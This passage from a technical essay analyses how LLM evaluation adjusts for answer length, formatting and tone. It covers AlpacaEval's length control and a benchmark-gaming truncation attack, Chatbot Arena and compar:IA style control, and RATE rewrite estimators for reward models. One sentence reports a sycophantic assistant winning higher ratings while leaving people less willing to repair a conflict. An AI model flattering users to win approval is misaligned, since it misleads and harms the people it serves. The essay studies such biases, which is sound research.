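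Claude 3 Opus, for example, had a raw win rate of 29.0%, which is 21.0 points below the baseline. Its length-controlled win rate was 40.4%, so its controlled direct effect was −9.6 points. Subtracting this from the raw deficit leaves 11.4 points, which may not be the effect of its shorter answers (1,388 characters on average, against 2,049 for the baseline). *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation when the treatment and the mediator interact, and the regression allows them to interact by giving each model its own φ. Because φ can differ between models, fixing the length difference at 500 characters could produce a different ranking.

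Anyone who wants to know how much length itself affects the verdict should look at φ, which the adjustment estimates and then discards.

### The results from 2024

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the win rates with those of the models' ordinary answers.

| Model | Concise: raw → length-controlled | Ordinary: raw → length-controlled | Detailed: raw → length-controlled |
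|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo the range shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. But Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2, although it shrank relative to the model's higher adjusted win rate. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, which a perfect adjustment would keep, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

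Removing the effect of length changed the leaderboard considerably. An older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model based on Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Proprietary models generally gained, and the models that fell the most places were open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

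Across 38 models, removing the effect of length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The bootstrap p-value for the increase was 0.07, so chance is a plausible explanation.

Even if the improvement in correlation were certain, it would be weak evidence for the causal claim, because Arena voters reward length too. *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected human votes comparing models in two stages, estimated positive length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394, though the interval for the first included zero. The Arena's own published value from 2024 was 0.249. If the judge rewarded length exactly as much as people do, removing its preference should make the benchmark agree less with an unadjusted human ranking. The rise to 0.98 therefore suggests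 that the judge had rewarded length more than people do, but it doesn't show that the adjusted win rates equal the controlled direct effect. A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if every adjusted win rate were ten points too high.

Cruder corrections also improved the correlation. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rate among answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate among shorter ones. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

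| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across the three length prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% |

Human votes adjusted for style would make a fairer comparison. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind Chatbot Arena, proposed such an adjustment, but it relies on a similar regression. Directly testing the causal claim would require an experiment that varies the length of answers.

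### What the estimate requires

According to *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, estimating a controlled direct effect requires controlling for confounding between treatment and outcome and between mediator and outcome. AlpacaEval's design removes the first kind because every model answers the same instructions. The second is harder to deal with because it requires that no unmeasured factor affect both the length of an answer and the verdict.

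The instruction term removes one such cause, the general difficulty of each instruction for the baseline, but it does not account for what a particular model knows. As in the regression on PRISM scores, if a model writes more about subjects it knows well, the length coefficient partly reflects its knowledge. If the model also writes more than the baseline on average, setting the length term to zero removes credit it earned for that knowledge. Statisticians often examine such problems with a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a missing common cause would have to be to overturn a result. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes adapting these analyses to the evaluation of language models as largely an open problem.

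A developer can cheat by deliberately creating a common cause of length and verdict. In the truncation attack, the developer cuts every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The quality of the original answer then determines both its final length and the verdict. Because the truncated answers lose and the full ones win, an unprotected regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the unprotected length-controlled rate was 25.9%.

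The defence is regularization, a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression explain wins and losses by the model's strength first and use length only for the remainder. This reduced the attacker's score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and had almost no effect on models that weren't gaming the metric. The length-balanced win rate is much easier to game. The same attack raised it by 40.8 points, presumably because a few good long answers can make up half of the score.

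The regression must also model the effect of length correctly. AlpacaEval uses the difference in length, so 300 extra characters count the same whether the baseline answer has 100 characters or 3,000. If the judge's preference depends on the relative difference instead, the adjustment will be too small for some instructions and too large for others.

The last requirement is overlap, meaning that the model must have written some answers about as long as the baseline's. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that AlpacaEval never checks this. If a model always writes more than the baseline, there is no data on how it would do at equal length.

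The penalty on φ, which protects against truncation, can make the adjustment too lenient for a model that is always verbose. Suppose the squashed length difference is 0.95 on every instruction, the model wins 60% of the time, and the instruction term is zero. Fitting the regression then requires θ_m − θ_b + 0.95φ_m = 0.41, which many combinations of θ_m − θ_b and φ_m satisfy equally well. The length-controlled win rate is 60% if φ_m = 0, 50% if φ_m = 0.43, and 38% if φ_m = 0.95. The penalty favours small values of φ_m, so the model will tend to keep the benefit of its verbosity.

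D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect they encountered such a case. They trained several versions of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on AlpacaEval and on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. One version, trained to imitate a stronger model, gave answers 1,883 characters longer than the original's. It gained 6.99 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval but at best 2.45 and 5.05 points on two editions of MixEval-Hard. Another version, whose answers grew by only 520 characters, showed the opposite pattern, gaining 5.08 points on AlpacaEval and at best 7.65 and 5.95 on MixEval-Hard. The comparison is suggestive, but the two benchmarks also test different abilities. Overlap also depends on length relative to the baseline's answers, while the 1,883 figure is relative to the original model's.

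When a model's answers and the baseline's don't overlap in length, one proposal is to ask the model for shorter or longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, instead use a variant of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a baseline answer in the same length range, so the analyst doesn't have to extrapolate. They tested models this way before and after training on preference pairs. The training still raised win rates, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval, which suggests that part of the usual gain comes from longer answers.

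Hu and colleagues also suggest that length may matter mainly because longer answers contain more information. When they pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row, the tripled answer's win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. When they asked for comprehensive answers instead, the win rate rose. Making an answer much shorter usually removes content, so "the same answer at the baseline's length" is not well defined until someone specifies what to cut or add.

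The difference between raw and length-controlled win rates matters most for very short answers. For GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, length control raised the win rate from 22.9% to 41.9%. The higher figure estimates how often the judge would prefer the answers if they were as long as the baseline's, so a developer who reads it as the judge's opinion of the answers as written will be badly misled.

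### Length control in current benchmarks

Researchers still report the adjusted figure, usually next to the raw one, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does. They also use the length correction to explain surprising results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes one model's low score to the correction because its answers were about 200 characters longer than a competing model's. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the low score could equally reflect worse answers.

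Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of difficult prompts and creative writing judged by an LLM, has built-in length control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which keeps the answers and verdicts unchanged and refits the Bradley-Terry model with the relative difference in length as an extra feature. This avoids AlpacaEval's reliance on absolute differences. The fit covers all the models jointly, so data from the other models also help estimate the effect of length for a verbose model, provided that length affects the verdict in the same way for all of them.

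Adjusting scores for length can change an experiment's apparent result. Weng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to maximize a quality score, and its raw score on the difficult prompts rose from 15.63 to 21.03. With length control, it rose only from 15.03 to 16.60. A second version, which was also rewarded for brevity, scored slightly lower than the first without length control (20.40) and slightly higher with it (17.30). The confidence intervals of the two length-controlled scores overlap, and Weng and colleagues do not treat the difference as significant.

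The size of the correction also depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* found that model families differ in how much they prefer wordy answers, so a correction fitted to one judge's verdicts may not suit another. Dubois and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges to repeat their evaluation of five models. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the length-controlled win rate of one version of GPT-4 was 30.2% with the usual judge, 20.5% with Claude and 34.3% with Mistral.

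## Adjusting public voting leaderboards for style and sentiment

Chatbot Arena, whose human ranking was the standard for judging AlpacaEval, has its own problem with style. The site picks two models at random for each question and, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, reveals their names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count, so a famous name can't win votes. A company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs the site instead of LMSYS.

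Because the models that answer each question are drawn at random, the votes are an experiment on models, and a higher score means that people prefer that model's answers as written. Length and formatting are not randomly assigned, so the votes provide only observational data on these features.

### Style terms in the Bradley-Terry regression

Arena ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry regression, in which β_m is the strength of model *m*. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four style terms:

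P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with

z = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃ + γ₄s₄.

The terms s₁ to s₄ compare the two answers on length (in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write), markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Each is a relative difference,

s = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

rescaled so that one unit is a standard deviation. The regression estimates the β's and γ's together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

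If two answers have 520 and 500 tokens, dividing the difference by the total gives 20/1,020, or 0.02 before rescaling. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 20/60, or 0.33, which is 17 times as much. AlpacaEval's formula treats the two pairs alike, although few readers would notice 20 extra tokens in a page of text and the same 20 tokens double the length of a one-line reply.

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of style terms:

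| Feature | Length term only | Formatting terms only | All four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 |

The length coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time. Lists have the next largest coefficient, which corresponds to a 51% win rate. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, because long answers tend to contain lists and the regression attributes some of the effect of length to lists.

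Five models tied for sixth place before the adjustment. Afterwards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth, Llama 3.1 405B was still sixth, Gemini 1.5 Flash was ninth, GPT-4o-mini was eleventh and Grok-2-mini was eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Adjusting only for formatting would have moved it up to eighth, and adjusting only for length would have moved it up to fourteenth, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. How far a model moves depends on the style of its answers as well as on the coefficients.

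The adjustment was prompted by a suspicion that GPT-4o-mini ranked too high and Claude too low, and these changes fit that suspicion. This is weak support for the method, because people rarely question an adjustment that produces the ranking they expected.

### Emoji and tone

By early 2025 the models on the site had become more emotionally expressive. That April, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone to the regression. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They told it to judge only the chatbot's style, word choice and emotional expression, and to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject.

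Very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, positive 0.015, neutral −0.026 and negative −0.043. The number of emoji made almost no difference (−0.004), and length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Without the length and markdown terms, the coefficients for very positive and neutral tone moved to 0.042 and −0.046, so very positive answers probably tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

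Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. The Llama case shows why a leaderboard might want such an adjustment. Meta had customized that version to optimize for human preference, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. But the new ranking controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone together, so tone may account for only a small part of the model's fall.

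Chen, Chiang and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat each of the others. The table gives the percentage of votes that the tone on the left won against the tone at the top:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Very negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 55 | 64 | 78 | 57 |
| Positive | – | 59 | 71 | 60 |
| Neutral | – | – | 64 | 46 |
| Negative | – | – | – | 35 |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This win rate is not adjusted for length, formatting or the model that wrote the answer. If the stronger models of early 2025 also wrote more positive answers, their strength explains part of the margin.

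Very negative answers do surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suspect that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where a polite answer fails the task. In that case the right tone depends on the prompt, and an average over all prompts can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harsh answers win 80% of the time when the user has asked for a roast and 40% of the time otherwise, and that 35% of harsh answers respond to such requests. Their overall win rate is then 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 40% = 54%, the published figure, but a developer who made all answers harsher because of it would lose votes on every other kind of question.

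Another possible reason very negative answers beat negative ones is that they are more often right. The examples LMArena published for each tone fit this explanation, though two examples prove little. In the very negative example, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies, bluntly but correctly, that this never happened and the question is nonsense. In the negative example, the chatbot scolds the user over the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong.

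### How Arena adjusts its rankings now

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes an answer longer and also more likely to be correct, so the length coefficient may partly reflect the value of the reasoning. LMSYS planned to run randomized trials on the effects of length, markdown and other features. Chen, Chiang and colleagues gave the same warning about tone, because positive answers may also be better.

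Arena does not appear to have published any such trial. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry between July 2025 and late October 2026 for a trial or for the sentiment terms, which the company had said it would soon add to every leaderboard category.

Arena still publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. For text, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported fairly stable style coefficients in votes from April to July 2025.

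In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun to turn some chats with a single model into votes between two models. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier turns came from a model by the same company. The correction for position is easy to defend, because an answer doesn't get better by appearing on the left. The correction for company is harder to defend. In the 2025 data, Gemini models did better when they continued a conversation with another Gemini model, but they may really have written better continuations. It is even harder to say how much of the advantage from length and formatting is deserved.

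### A test on French votes

The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, which applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first on the live leaderboard and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used about 137,000 French votes on 116 models to study what such an adjustment removes. Zilinskas works for compar:IA.

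Each estimate is the percentage by which an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its competitor. A 19% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 54%.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
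| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

As on Chatbot Arena, these features occur together, and the estimate for each depends on which others are in the regression. The effect sizes aren't comparable between the two sites, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference between answers instead of the relative difference that LMSYS used. Their data support LMSYS's choice, though. The estimated effect of length was +44.6% among short answers but only +6.3% among long ones, roughly as expected if readers notice relative differences.

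Varied vocabulary had the strongest positive association in the full regression, at +16.8%. Arena's style control leaves vocabulary out, and few people would call it a distortion. But a regression can adjust for vocabulary exactly as it adjusts for bold text, so someone has to decide which features count as style.

Voters' preferences also depend on the request, as they did with roasts. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds when users voted after a single question and 7.4% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Users chose whether to continue, so differences in the people and questions may explain this gap.

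Zilinskas and colleagues then compared each model's formatting habits with its rating. Models that used more bold, lists and headers had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. After style control the correlation was 0.46. It is tempting to read the drop as bias that the adjustment removed and the remainder as real quality, but the votes fit two different explanations:

- Bold text attracts votes whatever it highlights.
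- Voters care only about clear organization, and a model uses more bold in the answers that it has organized well.

The regression contains no measure of organization, so either explanation could produce the same coefficient for bold, the same point deductions for the same models and the same drop in the correlation from 0.60 to 0.46. The adjustment corrects a bias if the first explanation is right, but penalizes models for being clear if the second is. The remaining correlation of 0.46 may likewise reflect better answers from models that format heavily, or a preference for formatting that the four or five counted features don't capture.

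The change in a model's rating had a correlation of −0.98 with its average formatting, but this follows almost automatically from the method. On the rating scale that Zilinskas and colleagues use, a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, so the 19% for bold is worth about 30 points. A model whose answers always have one standard deviation more bold than its opponents' will lose about 30 points, and one with two standard deviations more will lose about 60. The same applies to headers and lists. Because the adjustment subtracts points in proportion to formatting, the changes would closely track formatting even if the lost points had reflected better answers.

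An outside measure of quality could help decide between the explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. Controlling for formatting lowered the rank correlation with all seven. For the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 with the full set of controls. This is mild evidence against the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability. However, only 10 to 38 models had scores on each benchmark, and the confidence interval for the effect of formatting control included zero for all seven. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved a long way on the live leaderboard, had no Epoch score.

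Even a clear fall in these correlations would not prove that the adjustment had removed real quality. Suppose voters favor formatting even when it doesn't improve the answer, and the more capable models also format more. This bias then moves the ranking closer to the benchmarks, and removing it can lower the correlations. Benchmarks of this kind also don't measure how clearly an answer explains something, which is the quality most likely to accompany good formatting.

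### Distortion or part of a good answer

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the company's leaderboard, which adjusts for length, markdown and loading time so that the ranking reflects ability instead of presentation. In the leaderboard's votes, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time.

The case for adjusting is strongest when a model's formatting is accidental. OpenAI's o3 did not consistently format its answers in markdown when Scale AI called it through the API, and controlling for markdown raised its rank from ninth to fifth. A developer can fix this with one line of instructions, so it reveals little about how well the model thinks. An unadjusted leaderboard also gives developers a reason to add bold text even when it doesn't make answers clearer.

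The adjustment for loading time is harder to justify. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they associate a long wait with careful thought. But many models are slow because they reason before answering, so the adjustment may take away credit for that reasoning. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh, while the ordinary version fell only to fourth. Scale AI concedes that unobserved confounders could explain the associations between users' preferences and all three features.

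*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) treats style as part of what makes an answer valuable. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how much users benefited from the models released between July 2024 and July 2025. More intelligent models accounted for 71% of the gain in coding, while improvements in features such as tone, readability and formatting accounted for at least 44% of the gain in practical guidance. Bold text, tables and lists were most valuable when people wanted information or practical advice. A recipe, for example, is easier to follow as numbered steps. A leaderboard that removes the effect of formatting will therefore underrate models that use it where it helps.

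This approach assumes that whatever users choose is good for them, so it can't detect when they choose answers that aren't. The assumption is reasonable for recipes but poor for flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a sycophantic assistant got higher ratings while making people less willing to repair a conflict.

Operators of a leaderboard that developers compete on may have good reason to adjust for features that are easy to imitate, even if the adjustment also removes some real differences in quality. Adjusting can improve developers' incentives, but that doesn't make the adjusted ranking a more accurate measure of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes.

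They also call for the experiment that LMSYS planned in 2024, in which a site would randomly vary the formatting of answers with identical content. They predict that if bold and headers mainly help voters navigate an unfamiliar answer, formatting should affect votes more after a single question than after a longer conversation. The experiment would be easy to run for markdown, because the site could display some answers as plain text. Varying length or tone is harder, because someone has to rewrite the answer.

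## Rewriting an answer twice to isolate one feature

In RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add or remove one feature, to estimate the feature's effect from the difference in score between the two versions. They then had the model rewrite the rewrite so that unintended changes would cancel out.

The scores come from reward models instead of people. This makes the measurement easier because a reward model keeps no memory of what it has scored, so an analyst can use it to score both versions. The only remaining difficulty is producing a good counterfactual answer.

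The results are weaker evidence about human raters. A reward model learns from human choices, but it can favour long answers even if people don't care about length, because the answers they chose in the training data happened to be both long and good. People can also have a bias that developers have trained out of the reward model. A RATE estimate therefore measures how much reward a chatbot would gain from a feature if a developer trained it on those scores. Researchers need human judgments of rewritten answers to find out whether people react the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared such judgments with the preferences of reward models.

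### One rewrite or two

The simplest estimate is the raw comparison, which is the mean score of the answers with the feature minus the mean score of those without it. It goes wrong whenever the two groups differ in other ways, as the flattering and plain answers did in the example of 200 hypothetical answers.

With a single rewrite, the analyst compares each answer with an altered version of it, so the topic and most of the content stay the same. For a double rewrite, GPT-4o switches the feature and then switches it back, and the analyst compares the two rewrites with each other instead of using the original.

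| Method | If the original has the feature | If the original lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | original − rewrite | rewrite − original |
| Double rewrite | rewrite of the rewrite − rewrite | rewrite − rewrite of the rewrite |

The average of the middle column estimates the effect on the treated (ATT), and the average of the last column estimates the effect on the untreated (ATU). Averaging the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group, gives the average treatment effect.

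Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with an answer that has the feature and also contains typos. The reward model gives it a score of −7.6. GPT-4o removes the feature and, unprompted, corrects the typos, which raises the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o puts the feature back, the typos stay corrected and the score stays at −5.6. The single rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the feature appears to lower the score by two points. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which shows that the typos lowered the original score and the feature had no effect.

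The second rewrite costs little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.

### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides the properties of an answer into three kinds. The feature is *w*, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Properties that a rewrite leaves alone, such as the topic and the language, are *z*. Properties that it may change by accident, such as grammar and formatting, are *ξ* (the Greek letter xi). The proof then needs two assumptions:

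- **Direction independence.** Every rewrite replaces *ξ* with a random draw from the same distribution, whether it adds the feature or removes it.
- **Additivity.** For a given prompt, the score is a sum, R = g(w, z) + h(ξ). Good grammar, for instance, adds the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature.

Take an answer that has the feature and whose accidental properties are ξ₀. The first rewrite scores g(0, z) + h(ξ₁) and the second scores g(1, z) + h(ξ₂). Subtracting the first from the second gives

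[g(1, z) − g(0, z)] + [h(ξ₂) − h(ξ₁)].

The first bracket is the true effect, because a perfect counterfactual pair would share ξ₀ and h(ξ₀) would cancel. The second bracket is the error. Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, h(ξ₁) and h(ξ₂) have the same mean, so the error averages to zero over many answers, though it can be large for a single answer.

With one rewrite, the difference is

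[g(1, z) − g(0, z)] + [h(ξ₀) − h(ξ₁)],

and the error doesn't average zero if GPT-4o writes more cleanly than the original author. In the typo example it is −2.0.

The algebra also shows how a single rewrite can give the right average effect even when the estimates for both groups of answers are wrong. Suppose GPT-4o's cleaner prose adds 2 points to any answer it rewrites. The estimated effect is then 2 points too low for answers that have the feature (the ATT) and 2 points too high for answers that lack it (the ATU). If each group makes up half of the data, these errors cancel in the average treatment effect.

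### Changes that depend on the direction

Direction independence is least plausible for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to delete them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra words alone add 0.2 to a score, and that GPT-4o's first rewrite also cleans up the prose, which adds 1.0. Each time GPT-4o lengthens an answer, it also adds facts worth 0.4, and each time it shortens one, it deletes facts worth 0.3.

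| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 6.0 | 6.0 − 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 6.5 | 6.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 7.1 | 7.1 − 6.5 = 0.6 |
| Short, 5.0 | 5.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 6.6 | 6.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 6.1 | 6.6 − 6.1 = 0.5 |

Comparing the two rewrites cancels the effect of cleaner prose on the ratings, as it should, but not the effect of added or deleted facts. As a result, the estimates are two and a half to three times the true effect. More rewrites wouldn't help, because each one would add or delete facts again.

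Deleted facts can also make an estimate too small if they are part of the feature being measured. In one of the samples that Reber and colleagues published, a user asks for hit songs of the early 2000s and gets a list of five, which the reward model ArmoRM scores at 0.102. GPT-4o's less helpful version mentions some songs from the 2000s but names none, and scores 0.059. When GPT-4o rewrites that version to be helpful again, the result opens with "Of course!" but still names no songs, and scores 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 with the single rewrite and only 0.009 with the double rewrite. GPT-4o could not have restored the list, because it saw neither the original answer nor the user's question during the second rewrite.

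This case is not unusual. Across the eight published samples in which the original answer was helpful, the estimate averages 0.038 with one rewrite and 0.001 with two. Reber and colleagues expect helpfulness to raise the score. If they are right, the second rewrite made the estimate worse for these answers.

Rewriting an answer to change its tone can also change whether it is true. When asked to make a positive answer negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a degree in criminal justice can do into a list of what it can't. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is about 0.07 whether the negative version is compared with the original or with the second rewrite. But only the negative version was false, so neither comparison shows how much of the 0.07 is due to tone.

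*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical correction for this kind of entanglement after a language model has generated the variants.

### Effects that depend on the quality of the prose

Additivity fails when a feature matters more in some kinds of prose than in others. Suppose a compliment adds 0.8 to the score of a clumsy answer but only 0.2 to that of a polished one, and every answer in the dataset is clumsy. One of them contains a compliment and scores 5.8, so it would score 5.0 without it. GPT-4o removes the compliment and polishes the prose, which brings the score to 7.0, and then restores the compliment, for 7.2. The double rewrite gives 0.2, a quarter of the true effect. It is the correct effect of a compliment in GPT-4o's prose, but the analyst wanted to know about the answers in the dataset. (The single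 rewrite does worse, at 5.8 − 7.0 = −1.2.)

This problem should be most serious for text that people wrote, such as the film reviews and forum posts in several of the experiments. Answers from a current chatbot already resemble the prose of the model that rewrites them.

### Tests with known answers

To check the method, Reber and colleagues built datasets in which they knew, or could reasonably assume, the true effect. In one test, the feature was whether a film review begins with a vowel, and they added typos to the reviews that did. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but the raw comparison includes the effect of the typos, and a single rewrite includes the effect of correcting them.

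In one of these reviews, GPT-4o changed the opening "I would have enjoyed" to "Had it not been" and corrected the spelling of that sentence, but left the rest garbled. The score rose from 0.052 to 0.062 and stayed there after the second rewrite. Across the four published samples that begin with a vowel, the average effect is −0.018 with one rewrite and 0.0001 with two.

Another test used a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, as the reward model. The feature was length, which should have almost no effect on whether an accurate classifier labels a film review positive. Reber and colleagues then gradually increased the correlation between length and sentiment. At first, half of the positive reviews were long; by the end, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The paper gives the sample size as 9,374, but the counts it lists after removing reviews too long for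 the classifier add up to 9,148.

As the link between length and sentiment grew stronger, the raw comparison gave larger estimates of the effect of length. At the extreme, it was just comparing positive reviews with negative ones. The RATE estimate stayed close to zero throughout because it compares each review with a longer or shorter version of itself.

The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on scores from the reward model ArmoRM. It used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of several attributes. The true effect is unknown but shouldn't depend on how the sample was drawn. When Reber and colleagues drew samples in which the helpful answers were increasingly complex, the raw estimate rose, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant. The double-rewrite estimate changed less than the single-rewrite one.

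These are good tests of whether rewriting removes confounding, but weak tests of direction independence. A sentiment classifier's scores depend little on facts, so they would hardly have changed if GPT-4o had added or deleted facts along with length. Changing the first letter of a review rarely affects its facts. The estimate for helpfulness was stable but could still be wrong, since an error that is the same in every sample wouldn't make the estimate vary between samples.

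### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to three open reward models. The raw comparison overstated the length bias of the first, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which suggests that much of its apparent length bias came from longer answers being better in other ways. The Korean company NCSOFT designed the second, OffsetBias, to correct several suspected biases of the first. OffsetBias no longer had the remaining length bias, but it penalized answers for being complex. The third, ArmoRM, had little length bias and did not penalize complexity.

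On ELI5, a collection of explanations from a Reddit forum, the estimated effect of length on ArmoRM's scores also differed greatly between one rewrite and two. In nine randomly drawn samples with published scores, the average effect was 0.018 with one rewrite and 0.001 with two. The likely reason is that GPT-4o's rewrites are tidier than the original forum posts.

The same samples cast some doubt on direction independence. An answer rewritten twice should be about as long as the original, with GPT-4o's grammar and formatting in place of the author's. If long and short posts are equally untidy, both should gain equally. But all five short posts gained, by 0.025 on average, while the four long posts lost 0.009 on average. This would happen if shortening a long post deleted facts that lengthening it didn't restore, whereas GPT-4o could pad a short post and then remove the padding without losing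 facts. Another possible explanation is that the long posts were better written to begin with, and nine posts are too few to decide between the two.

If direction independence fails, RATE could overstate or understate the effect of length. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer, as in the invented example, RATE overstates the effect, and the true length bias is even smaller than Reber and colleagues found. If it adds repetition, which lowers the score, RATE understates the effect.

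In one of the nine samples, the added length looks like repetition. The original answer explains in about 70 words why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good, and scored 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.127. It takes about 115 words, mentions the push and pull between opposing muscles twice and adds almost no information. The second rewrite, a summary of about 55 words, is shorter than the original and scored 0.138. Rewriting once, which compares the longer version with the original, gives a positive effect of length (+0.013). Rewriting twice, which compares the two rewrites, gives a negative one (−0.011). The negative figure is more credible as an effect of extra words, but it comes from comparing a padded answer with an unusually concise one, so it is weak evidence about answers that are longer because they explain more.

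So the raw comparison probably exaggerates how much reward models favour length for its own sake, but how much bias remains is uncertain. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that reward models still respond to length independently of content quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in newer reward models, even though their developers had trained them to have no length bias. These correlations are also raw comparisons, so longer answers may score higher partly because they are better.

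### The instruction defines the feature

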